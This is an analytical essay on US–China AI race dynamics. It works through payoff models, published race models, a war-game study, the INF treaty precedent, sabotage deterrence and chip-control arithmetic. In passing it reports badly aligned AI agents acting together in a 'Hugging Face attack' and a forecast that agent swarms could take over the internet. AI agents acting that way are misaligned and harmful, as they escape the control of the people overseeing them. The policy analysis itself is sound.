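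Simple mathematical models of a race leave out nearly everything about the United States and China, but they show exactly which beliefs and payoffs a decision to hold back depends on. The payoffs, leads and probabilities in the examples below, including those from published models, are illustrations, not estimates for the real countries.

### When trust is enough

Suppose each government chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. It can hold back a powerful new system until testing is finished, or race and deploy it at once. The points in the table show how good each result is for the government making the choice, counting both its position against the rival and its chance of avoiding an accident.

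| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 8 | 0 |
| Government races | 6 or 10 | 4 |

If both race, neither gains on the other and accidents become more likely, so each gets only 4. The open question is how much a government gets if it races alone.

Suppose a government gets 8 points if both sides hold back, 6 if it races alone, 4 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back then averages 8*p* points, and racing averages 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when 8*p* is greater than 4 + 2*p*, which is true when *p* is above 2/3. A government that puts this probability at 50 percent will race, because racing averages 5 points and holding back averages 4. If it raises its estimate to 80 percent, it will hold back, because holding back then averages 6.4 points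 and racing averages 5.6.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both governments would most prefer to hold back together, but both may race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. In this case, Sheehan's technical talks could raise each side's estimate of *p* and so change what both sides do, even without a treaty.

His "safety in parallel" requires no trust. In the table, the payoff for holding back alone would be more than 4, say 5, so a government would hold back whatever it expected its rival to do.

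Now suppose that racing alone is worth 10, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage. Racing then has an expected value of 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 6*p*. For holding back to be better, 8*p* would have to exceed 4 + 6*p*, which is impossible because *p* would have to be greater than 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing.

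### When a cheat may be caught

An agreement can still work in the prisoner's dilemma if each side has a good enough chance of catching the other cheating. Suppose both governments have promised to hold back, and each has probability *q* of catching the other if it secretly races. Once one catches the other, both race and each gets 4. Cheating on a rival that keeps its promise then has an expected payoff of 4*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 6*q*, while keeping the promise gives 8. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once *q* reaches 1/3.

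That threshold is low, but it depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the government is sure its rival is keeping the promise. A government with doubts must also consider the chance that the rival is cheating and won't be caught. With *q* at 1/2, keeping the promise yields 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and cheating yields 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so keeping it is better only if the government thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 2/3. Inspection that catches half of all cheating therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game that requires as much trust as the assurance game did.

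The calculation also assumes that a side caught cheating loses its whole head start. If that side still ends up with 7, the expected payoff from cheating is 10 − 3*q*, and the chance of detection has to reach 2/3 to deter cheating. A method that detects a secret training run only after the developer has finished the model may therefore deter very little.

McGuire's objection to signed limits amounts to the claim that a side gains a great deal by racing alone and that *q* is close to zero. If he is right on both points, a government should refuse to sign even if its officials trust their counterparts. A better way of catching cheats would answer his objection.

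### How much safety a leader can afford

In practice a developer can be more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice in a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and three quantities matter:

- *Capability* is how good a team is at building AI, on a scale from 0 to some maximum.
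- *Safety level* is how careful the team is, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It equals the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster, if that team wins.
- *Enmity* is how much a team minds the other winning. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 minus enmity if its rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster.

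Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader has chosen a safety level *s*. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard gets *s*(1 − enmity) on average. The laggard can instead cut its own precautions until its score just passes the leader's. Because the laggard is less capable, its safety level must then be slightly below *s* − lead. That level is also its chance of building a working AI, so it gets about *s* − lead on average.

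Cutting corners is worthwhile for the laggard if *s* − lead is greater than *s*(1 − enmity). Rearranging this gives *s* × enmity > lead, or *s* > lead ÷ enmity. The leader can therefore be as careful as lead ÷ enmity before it provokes the laggard into overtaking. It has no reason to be less careful than that, since it would still win and would only be adding to its own risk. Because a safety level can't be above 1, the result is:

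**Leader's safety level = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity)**

Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. If the leader tried 0.3, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.1. The laggard would prefer that almost 10 percent chance of building a working AI to the leader's victory, which is worth nothing to it. If the leader stays at 0.2, the laggard would have to drop all its precautions just to draw level.

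Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level to 0.4. A government can therefore make a race safer by getting further ahead or by making defeat less frightening for its rival, though some ways of getting ahead also increase enmity.

This formula measures a team's lead relative to the performance the team would give up by being completely safe. A six-month lead counts as only 0.25 if full precautions would set a developer back by two years, but it is more than enough for full safety if the delay would be three months. Working out how careful American companies can be without falling behind therefore requires estimating both their lead in months and how much time the precautions take.

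### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can become more dangerous when the teams learn how capable they are. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0 |
| Their own capability only | 33 percent |
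| Both capabilities | 42 percent |

A team that knows nothing has little to gain from cutting corners on safety. Lowering its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra one-point risk of disaster, which cancels out the gain.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak. Weak teams usually lose, so the danger comes mainly from races in which both teams are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams, because the leader can't be careful without losing its lead. In this example, close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

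The ranking of information levels by risk can change. If enmity is only 0.5 and skill matters much less than corner-cutting (capabilities between 0 and 0.5), the chance of disaster is 67 percent when both capabilities are known and 78 percent when each team knows only its own, but it is still lowest, at 50 percent, when the teams know neither.

The finding is about knowing how capable a rival is, so it is not an argument against the talks Sheehan wants, in which the two sides would discuss how they test for dangers. The two sides can't really stay ignorant of each other's capabilities anyway, because developers publish benchmark results and anyone can compare the models they release. According to the paper, secrecy can also interfere with building trust. But the finding does give countries a reason to be cautious about revealing unreleased models, since a rival could learn that the race is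 closer than it thought.

### Adding luck to the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Its model includes a number called decisiveness, which determines how reliably the higher score wins. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and about 88 percent of the time if it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the results match the earlier model's.

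Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. Disclosing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little. In the paper's main example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, disclosure makes the race safer, because a side that is behind has less reason to gamble when it knows the size of the gap.

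Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would take, and the United States began to put speed ahead of safety. For AI, this suggests that governments should be open about their capabilities early on and more careful about revealing them once both sides can see how to win.

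The paper's other historical cases are less persuasive. The strongest is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This fits the prediction that a country will take risks if it privately believes it is losing. However, the cases illustrate the model rather than test it, because the paper uses only one for each combination of secrecy and gap, and its example of a high-risk race is the space race, which it acknowledges was probably less risky than many others.

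In the calculations so far, only the winner's precautions matter. But both sides keep deploying AI systems during the race, and the loser's system could also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, both sides become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions but still bears the full loss of speed.

### Laggards that can wait or gamble

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a less reassuring conclusion in a preliminary draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Their race has many rounds, and in each one a country can deploy its technology or wait until it understands the technology better. Waiting may also let it catch up. A country that deploys can choose its most powerful version, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, or a weaker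 version it understands better.

Whether the laggard uses risky technology depends on how much it minds losing and how capable that technology is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard's technology isn't very capable, the laggard waits until it catches up. In those cases a wide gap is safer than a close race. But if hostility is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with the technology it has, it will use it despite the risk. Catching up would then reduce the danger, because the laggard could get the same performance from a version it understood better.

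The value of staying ahead therefore depends on whether the laggard still thinks it can win. A lead that makes the laggard give up reduces the risk, but one that leaves it desperate and still dangerous may be worse than no lead. Stafford and colleagues advise against using this finding to decide which country to help or hinder. They think reducing enmity between the countries may be more effective, because more enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

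They also found that making a technology safer can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, each attempt to deploy the most powerful version has some chance of causing a disaster. Neither country deploys that version when the chance is above about 20 percent, and both always do when it is below about 17 percent. An improvement that lowers the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent therefore leads both countries to deploy, and the total danger rises. Further improvements lower it again. The same thing can happen when one country shares a safety method with another, although the problem is smaller between bitter rivals, who would probably have deployed anyway.

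In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain that could prevent a race, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side needs an outside enforcer because both prefer the bargain to a race. When the rewards of coming first are high, however, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides falls within a certain range.

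### What happens when people play the game

The models assume governments calculate their best move. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what people did in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Two teams play governments, usually the American and the Chinese, and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what research to do, without knowing what the others are choosing. Teams may also act in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, another roll determines whether the system is safe.

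The paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its main findings are bleak:

- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When the facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, usually at least one team with substantial resources chose to cheat.
- In quite a few games the side that was behind attacked the leader, often through cyberspace, to stop it from deploying first.
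- No team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice explicitly in almost every game. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so.

Players got the best results when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and then agreed on rigorous checks. Even then, the ending usually depended on a dice roll.

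The evidence for these findings is weaker than the number of games suggests. Three facilitators listed what they remembered, and a colleague who had not run any games helped them group their answers. They had written records of only 17 games. All three had also helped design the game and write the paper, as they acknowledge. Some of the results may come from the game's rules. The facilitator made cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort players had put into verification, so the games can't independently show that verification works.

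The players were also a narrow group. Most sessions took place in Britain or the United States, and the only recorded Asian location was Singapore. The facilitators observed that China's team usually behaved more consistently than America's and took safety at least as seriously. This is poor evidence of what Beijing would do, because it likely reflects how Western people interested in AI imagine the Chinese government. The players also knew that the game would be over in a few hours, so a team could cheat in the last turn without ever having to deal with the other side again.

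A game can still reveal moves that a mathematical model leaves out. None of the models above lets the laggard attack the leader, yet players kept choosing that move. A government could use a similar exercise to find weak points in a draft agreement by asking experienced officials to break it, though not to estimate how likely a real government is to cheat.

### Where real states differ

The assumption that each country is a single player is the most likely to fail. Companies make most of the decisions about precautions, and the American ones are racing each other as well as China. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent when everyone's capability is known. An agreement between the two governments would leave much of that danger in place unless each could also restrain its own companies.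 In Intelligence Rising, American companies often acted without their government's knowledge.

There may also be no point at which one side wins the race, although all three models give a large prize to whoever finishes first. If AI instead brings its benefits gradually as factories and offices adopt it, which is how Kennedy describes China's aim, the side that comes second loses much less. The payoff for racing alone might then be closer to 6 than to 10, and trust could be enough for both sides to cooperate.

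Without a finish line, the two sides would also face the same choice again. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each races permanently once the other has cheated. A side that cheats gains 2 points once and loses 4 in every later round. Holding back is then worthwhile if, after each round, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. This is true even without inspectors, as long as each side can see afterwards what the other did. A government that expects a single decisive moment has no such reason for restraint, so belief in a finish line can itself make the race more dangerous.

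*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each added unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. In practice, some precautions reduce performance only slightly, and some make a product better. If complete safety required half the sacrifice in performance, a leader with the same lead could be twice as careful without falling behind, just as if its lead had doubled. Safety methods that sacrifice less performance might therefore do as much good as a longer lead, and they give a rival less to fear.

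The models also assume that both sides agree on how dangerous the technology is. Chan doubts that Chinese leaders expect a loss of control any time soon. If a laggard sees no danger, it will drop every precaution whenever that would let it win, however mild its hostility. The leader can then stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, from 0.4 when both sides see the danger. While the laggard sees no danger, better relations between the two countries would improve safety only if they ended the rivalry altogether.

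## Bargaining from a lead: peace through strength

Peace through strength is the view that a rival keeps the peace and accepts limits only when it faces a stronger opponent. For AI, it implies that the United States should get further ahead of China before it negotiates. McGuire and Dario Amodei both hold this view, though Amodei's version has changed since 2024.

### From a lead to an agreement

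The reasoning has four steps:

1. *Gain a lead.* American developers build models that are clearly more capable than the Chinese ones.
2. *Deny the rival key inputs.* The United States and its allies withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them, and try to stop distillation, so that the lead lasts.
3. *Use the margin to take care.* With the rival well behind, developers can hold a model back for testing without being overtaken.
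4. *Offer terms.* The rival can now choose between accepting limits in return for some of the benefits of AI, and continuing a contest it expects to lose.

Some invented numbers show how the last step should work. Suppose Beijing values winning the race at 10 points and losing it at 2, and gives itself a 30 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 4.4 points (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2), and Beijing will refuse any deal worth less. If chip controls cut its chance to 10 percent, racing is worth only 2.8, and a deal worth 3 becomes attractive.

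This assumes Beijing trusts Washington to keep the deal. If Beijing expects Washington to break its word half the time, leaving China with the loser's 2 points, the deal is worth only 2.5 points to Beijing, and it keeps racing. A lead lets the leader offer less to get an agreement, but it also makes the leader's promises less believable, because a side that is far ahead loses little by breaking them. In this example, Washington would have to offer more than 3.6 points or give Beijing something Washington couldn't take back.

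### Deterrence, bargaining power and dominance

People who call for a lead want it for different purposes, and often move between them without saying so.

*Deterrence* requires a country to be strong enough that its rival would gain nothing by attacking. It doesn't require an agreement or a large lead. Even a country that is slightly behind can deter an attack if it can defend itself or hit back.

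A country can use its lead as *bargaining power* to obtain limits that bind both sides. It must be willing to give something up in return, or the rival has no reason to sign.

A country with *lasting dominance* is so far ahead that it sets the rules without needing its rival's consent.

Seeking dominance can conflict with bargaining from a lead, because a rival that suspects a plan for dominance has little reason to bargain. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the Biden administration treated AI as a race that America could lead but not necessarily win, while the Trump administration treats it as one that America can and should win. Under Biden's view, it made sense to keep an advantage while working on shared dangers. Werbach thinks Xi's language about taking the lead and gaining advantages is closer to Biden's.

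### NATO's missiles, 1979–1987

The usual precedent for bargaining from strength is a dispute over nuclear missiles in Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The United States had no land-based missiles of similar range there. In December 1979 NATO ministers agreed to deploy 572 American missiles from 1983 and offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. This became known as the dual-track decision.

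In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles of this class. The Soviet Union refused. Huge crowds protested in Western Europe, but the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

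This case supports the four steps less than it first appears to. NATO began behind in this class of weapon, and the missiles it threatened to deploy would have restored the balance. It also made its offer on the day it announced the deployment, so Moscow knew from the start how it could prevent the deployment. McGuire's plan for AI puts the offer much later, after Beijing has given up hope of catching up.

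Historians disagree about why Moscow signed the INF Treaty. William Inboden, in *The Peacemaker* (2022), credits Reagan's combination of military pressure and diplomacy. The order of events supports him, since the Soviet Union rejected the zero option before the American missiles arrived and accepted a very similar deal once they were in place. Gorbachev's memoirs also give this view some support, since in them he condemned his predecessors' SS-20 deployment as reckless and compared the American missiles to a gun at his country's head.

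Other historians emphasise reassurance. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates Reagan's turn towards conciliation to January 1984, before Gorbachev took office, and links it partly to Reagan's fear of accidental nuclear war. Archie Brown's *The Human Factor* (2020) gives most of the credit to Gorbachev's own ideas. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) stresses contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. At a Moscow forum in February 1987, the physicist Andrei Sakharov urged the Soviet government to stop making a missile agreement conditional on limits to American missile defences. Gorbachev dropped the condition two weeks later.

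The two explanations account for different parts of the outcome. Without the American missiles, Moscow would have had nothing to gain by giving up its own. But the missiles had been in Europe for more than a year when Gorbachev took over, and the leaders before him had not agreed to a deal. The missiles gave the United States something to trade, but the treaty also required a Soviet leader who wanted to trade. We can't tell from one case whether a different leader would eventually have given in.

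The precedent is less encouraging for AI in two ways. The treaty came eight years after the decision, while estimates of the American lead in AI are in months. And the Chinese strategists who blame Gorbachev's concessions for the Soviet Union's decline have concluded that a country under pressure should not make similar ones.

### From the entente to pacing

Amodei described his version in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would gain an advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)", as quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, and offer to share the benefits of AI (the carrot) with more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its worst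 adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and took the same bargain.

Much of this is about bargaining power, but Amodei also hoped that democracies could turn their superiority into a durable advantage, perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a plan for dominance, especially since Amodei hoped in the same essay that AI would help people in authoritarian countries undermine their governments.

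Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more explicit about the order of events in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, if necessary, to get safety right. He thought the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, while China would accept safety rules and limits on its spread. The offer was partly meant to avoid a last-ditch attack on American AI projects. Aschenbrenner also warned that American companies protected their secrets so poorly that China might steal the lead.

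Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but says they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It also warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, similarly recommends extending the lead to give the United States "more time and leverage" to manage the risks of AI that does AI research.

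Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for American companies to slow down. He argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents could do together. If slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous, he writes, they could use the time to make the models much safer. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

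Much of the entente survives. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei still wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and he still wants to deny China chips. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to use its lead to scale up quickly and achieve military superiority, but now he wants its companies to use some of it for safety. He also says that his three steps don't have to happen strictly in order, so talks with Beijing no longer have to wait for victory. In November, Amodei (2026) praised the planned incident line with China in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and again called for "holding the line on export controls". He rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

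Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. NDTV notes that cheaper Chinese models threaten to take customers from it and OpenAI. That interest is a good reason to compare Anthropic's figures with other people's, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China, mainly because nobody knows how to control AGI, so getting there first would not put the winner in charge of it. By demanding more time, Amodei concedes some of this, although he still believes that careful developers can build such systems safely. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and considers it dangerous to give the American military such power.

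In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America must not fall far behind, but asks what it would be leading in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, or better drones. He suggests asking whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures and how long it will last. A lead of a few months on a leaderboard may matter a great deal for finding software flaws but hardly at all for making drones, which also takes minerals, factories and trained soldiers.

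### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offer a rival theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang is the executive behind the "AI War" advertisement. They argue that a bid for AI dominance would be so threatening that the other side would sabotage it. The saboteurs might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then move on to attacking power plants or data centres. Because each side knows the other could do this, neither tries to dominate. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

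MAIM and peace through strength imply nearly opposite advice about a large lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a decisive lead makes the rival willing to negotiate, provided that Washington makes its offer in time. Under MAIM, a state that appears to be gaining a decisive lead invites an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, though they still want the United States to compete hard and make more of its own chips. To keep the threat of sabotage from leading to war, they recommend that both states make clear what they would do at each stage of escalation and build large data centres away from cities.

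Critics doubt that sabotage can deter rivals as nuclear weapons do. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison is misleading, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first to stop something its rival is building. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), questioned whether either side could see well enough what the other was doing, or set it back for long.

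According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months. A Chinese official who followed only public releases would learn of a breakthrough late. One who relied on spies would have to guess whether a training run was routine or the start of a bid for dominance, and a wrong guess could start the conflict that the theory is supposed to prevent.

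MAIM is more persuasive as a warning than as a policy. Even if the threat of sabotage is an unreliable deterrent, a government might resort to sabotage once it believed it was about to lose for good. Anyone planning to get far ahead of China has to account for that risk.

### Chip controls in November 2026

In November the Trump administration combined pressure with diplomacy, tightening its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He added that the competition would not affect the understanding on human control of major military operations.

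Bessent was describing deterrence and defence, and did not say that the lead would bring China to accept limits. His claim is plausible for cyberattacks, because whoever has the better model can look for flaws before an attacker finds them. Anthropic reports that its Mythos model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But such fixes protect a hospital only if it installs them, however large America's lead is. A longer lead also would not stop criminals from using a Chinese open-weight model they had already downloaded.

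Chip controls can also provide leverage in two ways. They can weaken China's expectation of catching up, which makes a deal more attractive, or Washington can offer to loosen them in exchange for concessions, as NATO offered to cancel its missiles. McGuire recommends the first approach and, like Sheehan and Singer, rejects the second. But if the controls stay in place whatever Beijing does, Washington needs something else to offer at the fourth step.

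Salib and Simon Goldstein's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) comes closer to NATO's approach. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI and offer to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual agreement on the pace of development. This supplies the missing offer, but an agreement that let China reach equality would end the lead that Anthropic wants to preserve.

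The leverage that the controls provide is uncertain. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and that the ratio might reach 17 by 2027. Chinese companies call the controls their biggest constraint, yet according to Bessent they have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, while China tries to build its own chip industry. Companies may want the chips more than their government does. If so, permission to buy more H200s would be a weak offer in talks with Beijing.

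China has leverage too. NDTV reports that a truce over tariffs and rare earths, which American firms need for missiles and drones, has made Washington cautious. Kyle Chan adds that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Beijing could therefore respond to a threat to throttle China's AI by restricting supplies, which would slow American AI without any agreement on safety.

### How much time a lead can buy

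Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. This is an imperfect measure of the gap between China and America because, although the strongest open models are mostly Chinese, some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and American companies release open models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber abilities alone. ChinaTalk cites a direct comparison by Epoch that puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average. Because that comparison uses release dates, ChinaTalk would add two months for the models that American companies hold back.

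The table shows what different leads could pay for if the rival kept going at full speed.

| Lead | Share used by a two-week pause | One extra year, as a multiple of the lead | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (top of Asia Society's range) | 15 percent | 4 times | 8 times |
| 4 months (Epoch, open and closed models) | 12 percent | 3 times | 6 times |
| 7 months (Epoch, both countries; top of AISI's range) | 7 percent | 1.7 times | 3.4 times |
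| 12 months (top of McGuire's range; Anthropic's minimum aim) | 4 percent | 1 time | 2 times |
| 24 months (Anthropic's maximum aim) | 2 percent | half | 1 time |

A two-week pause uses about an eighth of a four-month lead. On any of these estimates, a developer that refuses to delay two weeks for testing can't reasonably blame China, although several such pauses a year would add up.

The extra year or two that Amodei wants is three to six times as long as the estimated four-month lead. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he says that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them and create a serious national security risk. By that reasoning, if the lead is four months, American companies can slow down by only four months. The rest of the time he wants would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down as well.

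A longer lead may not arrive soon enough. Kumari reports that Amodei expects chip controls and better security to widen the lead over the next three to five years, but in the same essay Amodei worries that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If both forecasts are right, developers will need the extra time years before chip controls provide most of it.

Chip controls are also limited in what they can achieve because a lead in time grows much more slowly than the advantage in computing power behind it. ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that relation held, a 24-month lead would require roughly 170 times China's computing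 power.

IFP also estimates that distillation erases about half of the 13 months. Stopping it completely would bring the lead to the bottom of Anthropic's range without more chips. If distillation continues at its current rate, a 12-month lead would require about 50 times China's computing power. Both figures are extrapolated a long way from a rough estimate, but they suggest that Washington would gain more from stopping distillation than from doubling its chip advantage again.

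### Whether China would slow down too

ChinaTalk disputes an assumption behind the arithmetic so far, that Chinese developers don't slow down when American ones do. It argues that Chinese companies save effort by following close behind. They distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and wait until expensive training data becomes cheap. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind now, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

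Whether slowing down shrinks the American lead depends on how companies do it. If they keep building at the same rate but release each model six months later, Chinese developers have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap may hold or even grow. If they cut the computing power or automation they use for research, their progress slows, and ChinaTalk predicts that they would lose part of their lead, though probably not all of it.

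Suppose the lead is seven months and American developers work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If Chinese developers keep to their full speed, the lead falls to one month. If having less to copy slows them by a quarter, they make nine months' worth of progress and the lead falls to four months. After a second year at the same speeds, it falls to one month. Working at half speed for two years gains one extra year, so in this example America could gain the shorter of Amodei's figures and still lead by a month. This result depends on the assumed one-quarter slowdown in Chinese progress, which nobody has measured.

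Protecting the lead also conflicts with using it to slow down. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block anyone who collects large numbers of answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the measures worked permanently, the lead would grow, but Chinese developers would depend less on American progress and would be less likely to slow down if American companies did. Washington can't count on both a 13-month lead from stopping the copying and a Chinese slowdown that depends on the copying continuing.

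### How a lead looks from behind

A government that builds up its strength for defence may still alarm its rival into doing the same. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. The Fudan scholar who described it in the Global Times points to America's AI Action Plan, which emphasises consolidating American leadership. He takes up a suggestion by Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, that America and China should learn from Cold War arms control. He sets the condition that each recognise the other's legitimate security interests.

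A rival that is behind also has more reason to catch up. Every restriction on American chips gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, and according to NDTV, China has kept narrowing the gap between the two countries' models despite the controls. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chips years before the controls began, and that Chinese manufacturers still can't make enough good ones. This reply is strong on chips but weaker on models, where Anthropic itself says that Chinese developers have stayed close by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models.

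A very large lead might provoke hostile action, not just imitation. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. "An overwhelming American lead is not simply a cushion," he writes, because China could think its chance to act is running out. Stafford and colleagues find a similar danger in their race model when a laggard is desperate but still able to win.

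Supporters of a lead can reasonably answer that the leader should make losing less frightening. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference and Amodei's offer to share the benefits are both attempts to do this. Such an offer has to come before the rival despairs, but both men's original plans put it near the end, when the leader has the least need to be generous. NATO's example suggests announcing the terms along with the build-up. Beijing would still have to believe them, and American talk of winning the race permanently makes that harder.

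### Spending the lead on speed

A lead allows caution but doesn't require it. A company that is seven months ahead can use the time for testing, or it can try to extend its lead. Trump's public position favours speed. Kumari reports, citing Reuters, that he said "whoever wins AI wins". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he described efforts to slow the industry as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

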